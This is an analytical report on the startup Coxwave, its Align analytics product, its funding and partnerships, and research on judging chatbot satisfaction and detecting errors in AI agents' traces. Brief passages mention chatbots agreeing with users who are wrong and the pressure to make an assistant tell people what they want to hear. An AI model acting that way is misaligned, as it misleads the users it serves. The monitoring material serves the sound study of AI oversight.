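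The lower figure is a problem for analytics, since most clients want to find complaints. Suppose a person and a judge each mark 10% of messages as dissatisfied. They would agree on 82% of messages by chance, mostly because both leave so many unmarked. If they agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.50. Despite the 91% agreement, the judge in this example finds only 55% of the messages that the person marked.

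When comparing two replies with a checklist, GPT-4o agreed with people 57.14% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63.27% of the time. Those percentages match 28 and 31 out of 49, so the sample may have been as small as 49 comparisons, in which case the two rates differ by only three comparisons. The best models of 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o and probably make fewer mistakes. But people would still disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them on questions of taste.

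All these checks compare the judge with other readers of the transcript, not with the user, who may have been annoyed without showing it. The shop can partly address this by testing whether its judge predicts the ratings customers leave, though the judge may do worse on the many customers who don't leave one.

Companies that use a judge should therefore test it on their own conversations. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a hamel.dev guide based on work with over 30 companies, recommends finding one expert whose opinion counts, having them review a set of examples, and rewriting the judge's instructions until its verdicts agree well enough with the expert's. The company then repeats the process periodically and after major changes. At the shop, the expert might be the head of customer service.

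Some tools make it easier to skip this work. The University of Notre Dame's article *Can we trust AI to judge* quotes a researcher praising an interactive evaluation tool because it doesn't need "ground truth" (a set of known correct answers). This lets people without technical training set up a judge quickly, but it also lets them use one without ever finding out how often it is wrong.

### Which steps Coxwave has confirmed

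Coxwave has described Align's results in much more detail than its methods.

| Step | What Coxwave has described | What it has not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Storing sessions | Automatic capture of conversations, with a software kit for sending data | Whether the stored data include an agent's tool calls |
| Searching | "Semantic" search with requests in plain language | Whether it uses vectors and cosine similarity |
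| Grouping | Topic clusters | The clustering method |
| Estimating satisfaction | Satisfaction signals for each session | Which signals it uses and how it weighs them |
| Judging replies | Scores for response quality | Whether a language model assigns them, which one, and how well it agrees with people |

Align's search almost certainly uses vectors, because software companies usually use "semantic search" to mean vector search. Align probably also uses a language-model judge. On the Eye On A.I. podcast, Lee discussed combining such judges with human review, although the episode's description does not explicitly state that Align does this.

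### Correcting the count for wrong flags

A client that sees "24% of sessions unsatisfactory" on a dashboard needs to know how often the judge is wrong. Three measures describe this:

- Recall is the share of the sessions that really were unsatisfactory that the judge flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of satisfactory sessions that the judge flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged sessions that really were unsatisfactory.

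Suppose the judge flags 2,400 of the shop's 10,000 sessions, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Let p be the true share of unsatisfactory sessions. The judge flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest, so:

0.24 = 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20

The true share is 20%, or 2,000 sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
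| Unsatisfactory | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Satisfactory | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 7,600 | 10,000 |

The dashboard's 24% is close to the true figure only because the judge's errors partly cancel out. The judge wrongly flagged 800 sessions and missed 400 that it should have flagged. Its precision is 1,600 / 2,400, or 67%, so an employee who reads the flagged sessions will find that a third of them were fine.

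The correction matters more when the shop compares topics. Suppose the judge flags 10% of chats about deliveries and 50% of chats about refunds, with the same error rates for both. The true share of unhappy customers for deliveries is then zero, because a judge with a 10% false-positive rate would flag that many chats even if every customer were happy. For refunds it is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 57%. The correction therefore widens the gap between the two topics from 40 percentage points to 57.

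They also understate improvements. If the shop fixes its assistant and the true share falls from 20% to 15%, the flagged share falls only from 24% to 20.5%. A manager would see a drop of 3.5 points when the real one was 5.

Precision is much lower for rare problems. If only 2% of sessions contained a serious fault, the same judge would correctly flag 160 of the 200 faulty sessions and wrongly flag 980 others. About six out of seven flags would be false alarms, and employees would probably soon stop reading them.

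All of this depends on knowing the judge's error rates. At the rates in the kappa example, where the judge flags 55% of the sessions a person marks as unsatisfactory and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the same 2,400 flags would mean that 38% of sessions were unsatisfactory, almost twice as many. To measure these rates, the shop must have people label a random sample of sessions, including some the judge did not flag, because reviewing only flagged sessions measures precision but not recall. If people label 300 sessions and find 60 unsatisfactory, a measured recall of 80% could easily be off by 10 points in either direction. The rates may also differ between languages and products, so a supplier's own test figures would not be enough to establish them for a new client.

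### Satisfied users with false answers

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not show whether the assistant's answers were true, because satisfaction reflects what customers believed when they left the chat. If the assistant wrongly says that the shop delivers on Saturdays, the customer may say thank you and give five stars, then wait at home on Saturday for a delivery that doesn't come. WildFeedback lists a user pointing out a factual error as one of its nine signs of dissatisfaction, but users can only point out the errors they notice.

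The interviews by Sharma and colleagues suggest that many errors go unnoticed. Four participants relied on a quick look at the answer instead of checking it in detail, which one described as "more of a gut check". Another, when short of time, copied and pasted the output. Some also found that chatbots agreed with them when they were wrong, which may please users while misleading them.

A correct answer can also leave a customer angry, such as when the assistant refuses a refund requested after the deadline. A shop that judged its assistant only by satisfaction would have a reason to make it more generous than the rules allow, or more willing to tell people what they want to hear.

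Align AI's *Beyond the Numbers*, a company blog post summarised on Plushcap, separates "objective" analytics, which covers accuracy, consistency and compliance with rules, from "subjective" analytics, which covers the user's experience. Its example is a chatbot whose correct information about Korean food satisfies some users and not others. Coxwave presents Align as combining the two kinds, and in its AWS description it promises to help clients reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up. False answers that users like are harder to catch, because the software needs a source of truth outside the conversation to detect them.

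The shop's own documents are the simplest source. A judge given the delivery policy can compare each answer with the text and flag contradictions. This works well for opening hours and prices, but it does not help when the policy is out of date or a customer asks about something no document covers.

Even without a reference, comparing the assistant's answers with each other can help find errors. The software can use vectors to find every session in which someone asked about Saturday delivery and check whether the assistant answered consistently. If the assistant told 300 customers yes and 40 no, at least one group probably got a false answer, unless the two groups live in different areas. This check misses errors that the assistant repeats every time.

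The shop can find errors that nobody noticed during the chat by using the user identifier to link sessions to later orders and complaints. For example, it can look for customers who seemed happy on Thursday but wrote in angrily on Monday. This evidence arrives late, and some customers never complain.

The shop can also have an employee check a random sample of the sessions that nobody flagged. If the employee checks 200 of the 7,600 and finds false answers in six, or 3%, that suggests about 230 such sessions in total, although with so few cases the real number could be anywhere from about 80 to 490. Once the employee has found an error, the search function is more useful than any satisfaction score because it can find the other customers who asked the same question, so the shop can write to them before Saturday.

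## Partnerships, consulting and a government grant in 2025

In the year before the round, Coxwave held events with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude AI models, and worked on a technical project with the chip company NVIDIA. It also took on consulting clients and won a Korean research grant. In a statement published by WowTale, the lead investor cited the work with Anthropic and NVIDIA as proof that Coxwave's technology is competitive. The NVIDIA project produced test results for Align's search function, but the work with Anthropic consisted of public events and produced no published test of Align.

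### Events with Anthropic

The Seoul Builder Summit on 19 March 2025 was Anthropic's first event in Korea. Anthropic's event page, *Seoul Builder Summit* (2025), names Coxwave as its partner and lists four Korean startups that would take part: Coxwave, Wrtn, LinqAlpha and Klleon. Coxwave had announced that it would lead the event's direction and programme, according to Venture Square's *Coxwave Hosts 'Korea Builder Summit'*, which uses the event's other name. Wrtn and Klleon had been among Align's first six customers, so Coxwave probably had a say in the guest list.

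Venture Square's *Anthropic Hosts 'Korea Builder Summit'* reports that Anthropic's announcement described Coxwave as a leading Korean AI safety company, but the announcement did not explain why. A year earlier, Coxwave had presented itself as an analytics company with the same main product. The announcement came out in late February 2025 and names Joowon Kim as chief executive, so Joowon Kim must have replaced Gi Jung Kim within the previous six months or so.

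The summit was mostly about Claude. *Anthropic Expands into Asia-Pacific, Including Korea* (Choo, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, presented Claude 3.7 and then discussed with Coxwave's product director, Yeop Lee, how Claude differs from ChatGPT. Krieger admitted that Claude still had trouble with Korean honorifics, the forms of speech that show respect. Lee praised Claude's contribution to business growth.

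At NextRise, a startup fair in Seoul in June 2025, Lee and Anthropic's Rachel Pang gave a joint talk on building products with Claude 4. They covered agents and common mistakes in adopting AI, according to Venture Square's *Coxwave, Anthropic and 'NextRise 2025' Share AI Introduction Strategy* (2025).

In November, the mobile operator SK Telecom announced that it had held a programming contest with Anthropic and Coxwave. More than 100 finalists had three hours to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to build something useful for everyday work. The winners made a system that detects phone scams during a call. Financial News's *SKT* (2025) names Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann as a judge but does not describe Coxwave's role.

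### The OpenAI hackathon

WowTale's report on the funding round also lists OpenAI among the companies that co-hosted events with Coxwave in 2025. However, Coxwave and OpenAI held their hackathon on 20 January 2026, six days after the Korean funding announcement. Coxwave had announced the hackathon on 10 December, according to Venture Square's *Coxwave and OpenAI Host Joint Hackathon*, so the investors could have known it was planned. The lead investor's statement does not name OpenAI.

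At Coxwave and OpenAI's joint hackathon, 50 developers in 16 teams spent the day building agents for companies. About six people had applied for each place. Venture Square's *Coxwave and OpenAI Successfully Complete Joint Hackathon* reports that the winning team made an agent that creates stories for game studios. OpenAI supplied training and mentors, and the prizes were $50,000 in credits for its services. SK Telecom had similarly given its winners credits for Claude. Events like these introduce developers to an AI company's products, so the company has a good reason to hold them regardless of any opinion it has of Align.

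### Did the events validate Align?

There is a reasonable case that Anthropic and OpenAI assessed Coxwave before working with it. Anthropic had good reason to choose its first partner in a new country carefully, and it worked with Coxwave twice more in the same year. OpenAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, then chose Coxwave too. Some staff at the two companies may well have tried Align before agreeing to appear alongside Coxwave.

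Coxwave could have been an excellent partner for all four events even if Align worked badly, because the role required contacts among Korean developers, good speakers and the ability to run an event. These also help a company that sells consulting, since founders and engineers in the audience may become clients. They are a sensible reason to invest in Coxwave, separate from the quality of its technology.

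A purchase would be stronger evidence, such as Anthropic paying to use Align on conversations with Claude. Vercel Daily's *How Coxwave delivers GenAI value faster with Vercel* lists Anthropic among the companies that Coxwave's consulting arm and Align "support". This is weak evidence of a sale because the article promotes Vercel, a web hosting company, and does not separate Align's customers from consulting clients. "Support" might also include helping to organise a summit.

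### The NVIDIA project

NVIDIA's *Boost Embedding Model Accuracy for Custom Information Retrieval* describes how Coxwave trained an embedding model to search conversations, and confirms that Align's search uses vectors. NVIDIA's blog index *NeMo Curator* dates the article to 25 June 2025.

The embedding model first picks out conversations, or parts of them, that seem relevant. A second model, called a reranker, examines these more closely and improves their order. A language model can then use the best ones to write an answer. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

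Coxwave started with about 2.4 million conversations, some from open-source collections and some synthetic, meaning that software had generated them. It used NVIDIA's NeMo Curator software to remove about three quarters of them:

| Step | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| Original collection | 2.47 million |
| Remove exact and near-exact copies | 2.35 million |
| Remove conversations with almost the same meaning | 1.08 million |
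| Remove those that a classifier rated as lower quality | 610,000 |
| Remove those with too much punctuation, repetition or too many web addresses | 605,000 |

To find near-exact copies, the software estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in the two combined. If the pieces are words, "my kettle arrived cracked" and "my toaster arrived cracked" share three of their five distinct words, a similarity of 0.6. "My kettle arrived cracked" and "the kettle was broken on delivery" share only one of nine, or 0.11, although they describe much the same problem. The next step therefore compares vectors instead of words, and removed far more conversations than any other step.

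For each remaining conversation, Coxwave generated two search requests that matched it and three "hard negatives", requests that look relevant but do not match. For a chat about a kettle that arrived cracked, a hard negative might be "find customers who broke their own kettle". Such examples teach the model not to rely on shared words alone. The process produced about 3 million pairs of requests and conversations, and Coxwave kept the 2.5 million that passed its quality checks.

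It then tested the model with 1,500 requests on 9,100 conversations, using two measures. Recall@10 is the share of all relevant conversations that appear in the first ten results. NDCG@10 also takes their order into account:

DCG@10 = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for positions i = 1 to 10

In the simplest version, relᵢ is 1 if the result in position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Dividing the sum by the highest possible sum gives NDCG@10, which is 1 for a perfect order. Suppose two conversations are relevant and the search ranks them first and third. The sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the highest possible sum is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and NDCG@10 is 0.92. Recall@10 is 1, because both conversations are in the top ten.

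Coxwave's model did 15–16% better on both measures than the next best open-source or commercial model in the comparison. With 1,500 requests, chance would rarely move a score by more than two or three percentage points, so the lead is probably real for this set of conversations. Removing data also cut training time from 32 hours to five or six. Coxwave's research lead, Sangyeop Kim, credits the data preparation with a smaller accuracy gain of about 12%, but Kim may have been comparing the model with an earlier version rather than with competitors.

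This test is the best published evidence for any part of Align, but Coxwave ran it itself, and NVIDIA does not explain where the 9,100 conversations came from. If they came from Coxwave's training collection, its model had an advantage over general-purpose models that had never seen such material. Results on real clients' conversations could differ. The test also covered only search, not the detection of agents' mistakes.

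NVIDIA's part in the project was also more limited than "collaboration" might suggest. Coxwave used NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's free, open-source software, and NVIDIA published the results to encourage other companies to use it too. NVIDIA lists Coxwave among eight of its customers, but has not announced that it uses Align.

In December 2025, Coxwave described the work with NVIDIA differently, claiming to have gained "LLM lightweight technology" from it, according to Venture Square's *Coxwave Selected as a Global R&D Partner*. The Korean term means making large language models (LLMs) lighter, so that they need less computing power. One common method is to store each of a model's numbers less precisely. A model with 8 billion numbers takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

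NVIDIA's article does not describe compression of this kind, but it does report that careful data preparation let Coxwave use smaller embedding models, which may be what the company meant. If not, there was a second project that neither company has described publicly. Smaller models would be valuable to Coxwave either way, because running a large one on every step an agent takes could be expensive.

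### AX consulting and EduTab

Coxwave AX helps clients from the first idea for an AI product to business growth, according to OpenAI and Coxwave's event page, *OpenAI Coxwave Hackathon*. In 2024, Coxwave worked with Korea Financial IT to develop a chatbot for "conditional search", which in Korean finance usually means finding shares that meet chosen criteria. The project seems to have been an example of this kind of work.

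By January 2026, AX had completed projects for more than ten clients in Korea and abroad, including online retailers, public institutions, consultancies, and conference and exhibition companies, WowTale reports. Two of the four clients Coxwave named are Indian: PwC India, part of a Big Four accounting firm, and the Economic Times, a business newspaper. This fits Coxwave's earlier plan for an office in India and its 2024 partnership with Fundamento, an Indian AI company. PwC may also be the Big Four firm with which Coxwave was about to sign a contract in August 2024.

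The other two clients, Meta and Microsoft, are the most impressive, but it is hardest to tell what Coxwave did for them. Both employ thousands of AI specialists, so neither is likely to have needed a small Korean company to plan its use of AI. A local office may have hired Coxwave for a single project or a series of workshops. Coxwave has not described the work or its price, so it could be anything from a one-day workshop to a large contract.

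In September 2025 Coxwave launched EduTab, an AI product for education companies. Its clients include Fast Campus and Hackers, two large Korean course providers. Fast Campus had also been one of Align's first six customers about two years earlier. Its continued business with Coxwave is a better sign of satisfaction than a new client would be, although Coxwave has not disclosed whether Fast Campus still uses Align. WowTale describes EduTab as part of the consulting business, but if Coxwave can sell the same product to many schools with few changes, its revenue from EduTab will be more like that of a software business.

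### Why the split between software and consulting matters

Coxwave has not published its revenue or how much of it comes from consulting. That share can greatly affect a company's value to investors. Suppose 80% of software revenue remains after the direct costs of serving customers, and 30% of consulting revenue remains after consultants' pay. A company with KRW 2 billion in sales would have KRW 1.35 billion left for research, marketing and other expenses if three quarters of its sales came from software and the rest from consulting, but KRW 850 million if the shares were reversed. Software clients also tend to pay every month until they cancel, whereas a consulting project ends and the company has to find another.

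Yet consulting can be tempting for a young company. At $599 a month, one unit of Align's Pro Plan brings in about KRW 10.5 million a year, though large clients probably pay more. To earn KRW 1 billion, Coxwave would need about 95 such subscriptions, or ten consulting projects at a hypothetical KRW 100 million each. Consulting sales of that size could easily make Coxwave look like a growing software company even if most of its revenue came from its employees' time.

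Consulting may also help the software business. While building a chatbot for a client, Coxwave's staff can learn where it fails and then suggest Align to monitor it. Investors would find it useful to know how many AX clients later subscribed. Selling both services also creates a conflict of interest, because Coxwave would be selling the tool used to evaluate its own consultants' work.

### The Scale-up TIPS grant

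On 1 December 2025, Coxwave announced that the Ministry of SMEs and Startups had selected it for the global branch of Scale-up TIPS, a programme that funds research at small technology companies. Coxwave will receive KRW 1.5 billion over three years, about a fifth of what it raised from investors six weeks later. The annual KRW 500 million would pay for about five engineers if each costs KRW 100 million a year including overheads.

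The government does not normally take shares in return for a research grant. If Coxwave was worth $20–30 million, which is a guess, raising the same amount from investors would have meant selling them about 3–5% of the company.

Coxwave attributed its selection to its experience in monitoring and analysing AI products and its ability to expand abroad. Venture Square does not report the ministry's reasons, the number of applicants or the scores. In TIPS programmes, an approved investment firm generally invests its own money in a company and recommends it, and the government then decides whether to add research funding. The announcement does not name a recommending firm, but if there was one, the ministry relied partly on an investor's judgement, so the grant and the funding round are not fully independent signs of quality.

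The grant is still better evidence of technical ability than the events, because applicants for research money normally must submit a detailed plan for experts to assess. Kim said the selection recognized Coxwave's ability to make agents reliable. But the money is for developing a way to detect anomalies in an agent's sequence of actions, so the ministry was backing a proposal rather than a finished product. The three-year grant runs until about the end of 2028. Coxwave may release parts of the technology earlier, but the research project behind its agent monitoring had only just begun when it presented the monitoring to investors in January 2026.

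## Detecting errors in the steps an AI agent takes

The Scale-up TIPS grant pays for research on "multi-action sequence analysis and anomaly detection". That is, Coxwave wants to build software that reads the traces of AI agents and flags runs that probably contain an error, even when nothing has visibly failed.

According to Venture Square, Coxwave contrasted this with existing commercial products, which it says concentrate on observability. Observability software records what a system does at each step so that engineers can find where a fault began. But engineers need a reason to check these records, such as a crash or a complaint. The online shop's customer who received a refund for the toaster instead of the cheaper kettle has little reason to complain, so the software could record all the evidence without anyone looking at it.

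Researchers call such cases silent failures. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists several kinds: an agent may switch to irrelevant tools, repeat the same steps in a loop, leave out details the user asked for, or fail to notice that a tool has returned nonsense. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a complete log may not settle what went wrong, because several explanations may fit the evidence.

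Coxwave plans to check an agent's final answer and its trace together. Its software would check the answer for high-risk content, unsupported claims and distorted data, and the trace for unintended behaviour, inconsistency and wrong tool calls. The company has not published its methods, but researchers elsewhere have described ways to perform each check.

### Checking the final answer

High-risk content is the easiest to find. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on errors in agents' runs, mentions two common tools: hand-written rules and separate models that filter text. The shop could write a rule that marks every reply about a refund as high-risk. The rule would mark the toaster reply but also every reply about a correct refund, so the shop could only use it to choose which runs to check more closely.

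Software can find unsupported claims by comparing an agent's answer with the results its tools returned. For example, if an assistant tells a customer that their money is on its way, and the payment service has confirmed a refund, the reply passes the check.

Deciding what counts as support is harder than it sounds. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares an automatic measure of support with a language-model judge on the same 1,917 traces. The automatic measure accepted 20.9% of the answers and the judge accepted 6.4%. They agreed 77.6% of the time, mostly because both rejected most answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. These percentages imply that both methods accepted only about 2.5% of the answers. A client that switched from one method to the other would get a very different list of suspicious runs.

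Distorted data means that the answer misstates its source. If the order database lists a price of KRW 39,000 and the reply gives KRW 93,000, a judge or a short program that compares numbers can detect the difference. The toaster reply contains no amount or product name, so there is nothing to compare. The shop could make its assistant easier to check by requiring both in every refund message. A mistaken reply such as "I have refunded KRW 59,000 for your kettle" would then contradict the order record.

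*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested how much a judge can learn from an agent's answer alone. It simulated a customer-support desk where a script handled refund requests correctly, then created each fault by making one change to a run. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. One type was a refund of the wrong amount. Four of the six types left the answer to the customer unchanged.

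Qwen2.5 14B, a medium-sized open model, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults in those four types when it read only the customer's request and the reply. It flagged the matching correct runs exactly as often, because the text it read was identical, so its apparent recall came entirely from its general tendency to flag runs. When the same model then read every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

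But reading the steps did not make the model good at checking the reply. Another type of fault added an invented promise to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". The model caught one of the four invented sentences, about a voucher, all eight times it appeared. It caught the other three only once in 42 tries combined. So Coxwave's plan to check answers and traces separately makes sense if the answer check compares each claim with the evidence.

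### Checking tool calls and consistency

Some wrong tool calls break a rule that a programmer can write down. Mohammadi's checker had eight such rules, including that an agent must confirm eligibility before it moves money and must refund exactly the authorised amount. It caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, which no rule covered. An extra rule requiring a fixed order of tools caught every fault of one missed type. However, when Mohammadi let a real model run the support desk, the same rule flagged 27 of 47 runs that the original checker had passed. Agents often reach a correct result by a different route, and strict rules flag those runs as errors.

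The toaster refund would pass a rule against invented values because KRW 59,000 appears in the order record. It would fail a rule requiring an eligibility check before payment, because the assistant went straight from the order database to the payment service. Every other refund this assistant makes would also fail that rule, so the shop would learn that its process has a gap but not that this customer got the wrong refund.

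The customer wrote about a kettle, the database listed it at KRW 39,000, and the assistant requested a refund of KRW 59,000. Each step looks fine alone, so a consistency check has the best chance of finding the mistake. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) describes such actions, which appear normal until compared with the user's statements and earlier tool results.

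This is a good reason for Coxwave's plan to analyse whole conversations and build models that can handle long ones. If the customer had named the kettle ten messages earlier and later written only "please refund it", a check that started at the last message could not have identified what "it" was.

A judge that reads every step could make the comparison. Mohammadi's judge did so for all 50 refunds of the wrong amount, but the replies in those runs still stated the correct amount, an extra clue that the toaster reply doesn't provide.

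### Scoring how improbable a run is

Unintended behaviour is a broader category, and nobody can write a rule for every form of it. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) describes an agent that had to find young cats for adoption in Seattle. The website had already filled in Columbus, Ohio, as the location, and the agent added "Seattle, WA" after it instead of replacing it. It then kept retyping the text without fixing the field. Every action was valid, and the agent's confidence stayed high. A monitor that measured repetition flagged the problem at step 6, ten steps before the test environment stopped the run.

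Anomaly detection generalises this idea. The software learns what normal runs look like and scores each new run by how much it differs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows how to prepare traces for one simple version. It sorts the steps into a small number of states, such as "order lookup" or "payment", and counts how often each state follows each other one. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. A run's anomaly score can then be its average improbability per step:

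A = −(1/n) Σ ln P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁), for steps i = 1 to n

Here sᵢ is the state at step i, s₀ is the start of the run, and P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁) is the share of past cases of sᵢ₋₁ in which sᵢ came next. The logarithm turns a small probability into a large score. Dividing by n prevents long runs from looking strange just because they are long.

Suppose 95% of the shop's past runs began with an order lookup. After a lookup, 60% continued with a payment, 38% with a reply and 2% with another lookup. After a payment, 98% continued with a reply. The probability that an agent looks up the order four times in a row and then replies is 0.95 × 0.02³ × 0.38, or about three in a million, which gives a score of 2.55. The toaster run went from lookup to payment to reply, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.56 and a score of 0.19.

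A correct kettle refund would get the same score, because the chain records a payment but not what it was for. The shop could split "payment" into two states, depending on whether the amount matches the item the customer named. Mismatches would be rare and would score highly. But the software would then need to recognise mismatches, which was the original difficulty.

An improbable run can also be correct. A customer who returns six items from three orders may lead the agent to take steps it has never taken before, without any mistake. A worse problem is that the software can learn to treat common errors as normal, for example if the agent often refunds the wrong item and nobody notices.

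More elaborate detectors replace the states with vectors, which preserve more detail. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model on successful runs to predict the vector of each step, then scores the step by the squared distance between its predicted and actual vectors. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports that averaging all the steps of a run into one vector worked poorly, because a single odd step had too little effect on the average. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, stayed below 0.70. Comparing the run with the user's task raised it to about 0.82.

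### Finding errors in long traces

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first large tests of whether language models can find errors in traces. It used 148 traces of agents that researched questions or fixed software bugs. Four annotators with software experience marked the location and type of 841 errors. Each trace took 30 to 40 minutes to annotate.

Eight models then tried to list the errors in each trace. The main measure, joint accuracy, counts a reported error as correct only if both its location and its type match the annotators' labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 18% on the research traces and 5% on the coding traces. The coding traces were too long for three models to read. Most models were very poor at recognising when an agent had chosen the wrong tool, one of the faults Coxwave wants to detect. OpenAI's o3 was the main exception, with an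 F1 score of 0.53.

A year later, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) reported much better results. The method used GPT-5.4 to check each model call and tool call separately, and added checks on the whole run for problems such as repeated calls.

| Method | Joint accuracy, research traces | Joint accuracy, coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the whole trace (2025) | 18.3% | 5.0% |
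| GPT-5.4 reads the whole trace (2026) | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 checks step by step (2026) | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer model did no better than the older one when it had to read everything at once, so the improvement seems to come from dividing up the work. This should encourage a small company like Coxwave, which can design a better procedure even though it cannot build the strongest models. Dividing up the work also requires many more model calls, as TRAIL's traces average about 13 recorded steps.

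There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Joint accuracy is the share of a system's reported errors that are correct detections, so it does not penalise missed errors. Madvil and colleagues tested their own system, and they work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. They also found mistakes in the labels. In one trace, an agent made the same malformed request several times, and the annotators blamed the tool in steps 4 and 5 but the model in steps 6 and 7.

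Deepchecks' system uses ordinary observability records and adds a verdict to each step, so the distinction between observability and error detection was already less clear in 2026 than Coxwave's announcement suggested.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set the related task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Their Who&When benchmark contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the toaster run, that error is the request to refund KRW 59,000.

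Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the errors and were still unsure about 15–30% of their decisions. The researchers then tried three ways of using a language model to find the errors: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step.

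Results from 2026 are better but vary widely:

- In August, *CatchBench* (2026) tested eleven models that read the whole log of 126 Who&When runs. Eight of them named the right step in 33–45% of cases.
- Also in August, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, after removing irrelevant details from the logs.
- In October, *ReCast* (2026) tested models that went step by step, including GPT-5.6 Luna. They scored between 11% and 32% on Who&When and another benchmark, TraceElephant.

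*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently perform better on the Who&When benchmark, and that closed commercial models were only modestly ahead of much smaller open ones on the longer traces.

Some of these scores are also less impressive than they look, because errors tend to occur in predictable places. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tried a rule that always names the last step as the error, without reading the run. On three sets of failed customer-service runs, it was right 67–96% of the time and beat every method they tested. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels put the error at the point where they did. On the hand-built system in Who&When, the rule scores 12%, compared with the best method's 8.8% in 2025,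 though the best published result on that part had since risen to 28%. If Coxwave publishes accuracy figures for its own system, it should compare them with a rule like this.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that a method that learned only from successful runs did worse at finding the decisive step than one that also learned from failed runs. Coxwave may be drawn to the first method because it will probably have many normal traces and few labelled failures. But the failed runs in the paper did not need labels for each step, which would make them much easier to collect.

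### Deciding which runs have failed

Who&When contains only failures, and nearly all of TRAIL's traces contain errors. Coxwave's software would instead have to find a few bad runs among many good ones.

Pathak and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, tested this on more than 5,000 recorded runs of a stock market assistant and a research-writing assistant. They described each run with 16 features, such as its length, duration and number of tool calls. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, correctly classified 98% of the stock market runs and 95% of the research-writing runs. SVDD, which learned only from normal runs, reached 96% and 90%. Both methods cost far less to run than a language model.

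These figures probably overstate how well the methods would find subtle errors. The researchers labelled a run anomalous if it used any agent or tool more than once, recorded an error or departed from the expected path. The most informative features included the number of steps and tool calls, so the detectors could do well largely by learning that rule. They mainly missed short runs that took a slightly wrong path. The toaster refund would count as normal under the labelling rule because the assistant used each expected tool once, in the expected order.

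Naagarajan and Streif used a stricter definition. Their 660 runs came from simulated airline and retail customer service, and a run succeeded only if the database ended in the right state. The toaster refund would therefore count as a failure. Their detector measured how far the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model as it selects an action, were from those in successful runs.

They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random failed run a higher score than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5.

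| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Text of the run | 0.551 |
| Language-model judge | 0.433 |

The activations gave the best results, but Coxwave may not be able to use them, because companies that pay to use a model such as Claude or GPT receive its text and tool calls but not its activations. Even the activations scored only 0.624 on failures without any tool error, which were taken from this and an earlier set of runs.

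Naagarajan and Streif's judge did poorly, calling 99% of the runs failures, while Mohammadi's found every fault of four types, but the two judges had different tasks. Mohammadi's had a written procedure to compare with each step, and each fault was a single deliberate change. Naagarajan and Streif's had to decide whether a run had succeeded, even though successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message.

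Mohammadi's judge also did worse on natural mistakes. A real model handled 60 cases, and the automatic checks found faults in 13 of them. The step-checking judge flagged six of those 13, and four of the 47 in which the checks found no fault. The sample is small, but it suggests that tests with artificial faults make detectors look better than they are. Coxwave would need to test its software on errors that clients' agents make.

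### False alarms when faults are rare

As with rare problems in chats, even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the shop's assistant makes a mistake in 500 of 100,000 runs (0.5%), and the detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Correct | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
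| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Its precision is 450 / 2,440, or 18%, so more than four out of five alarms are false. Correct runs outnumber faulty ones by 199 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 2% of them produces many false alarms.

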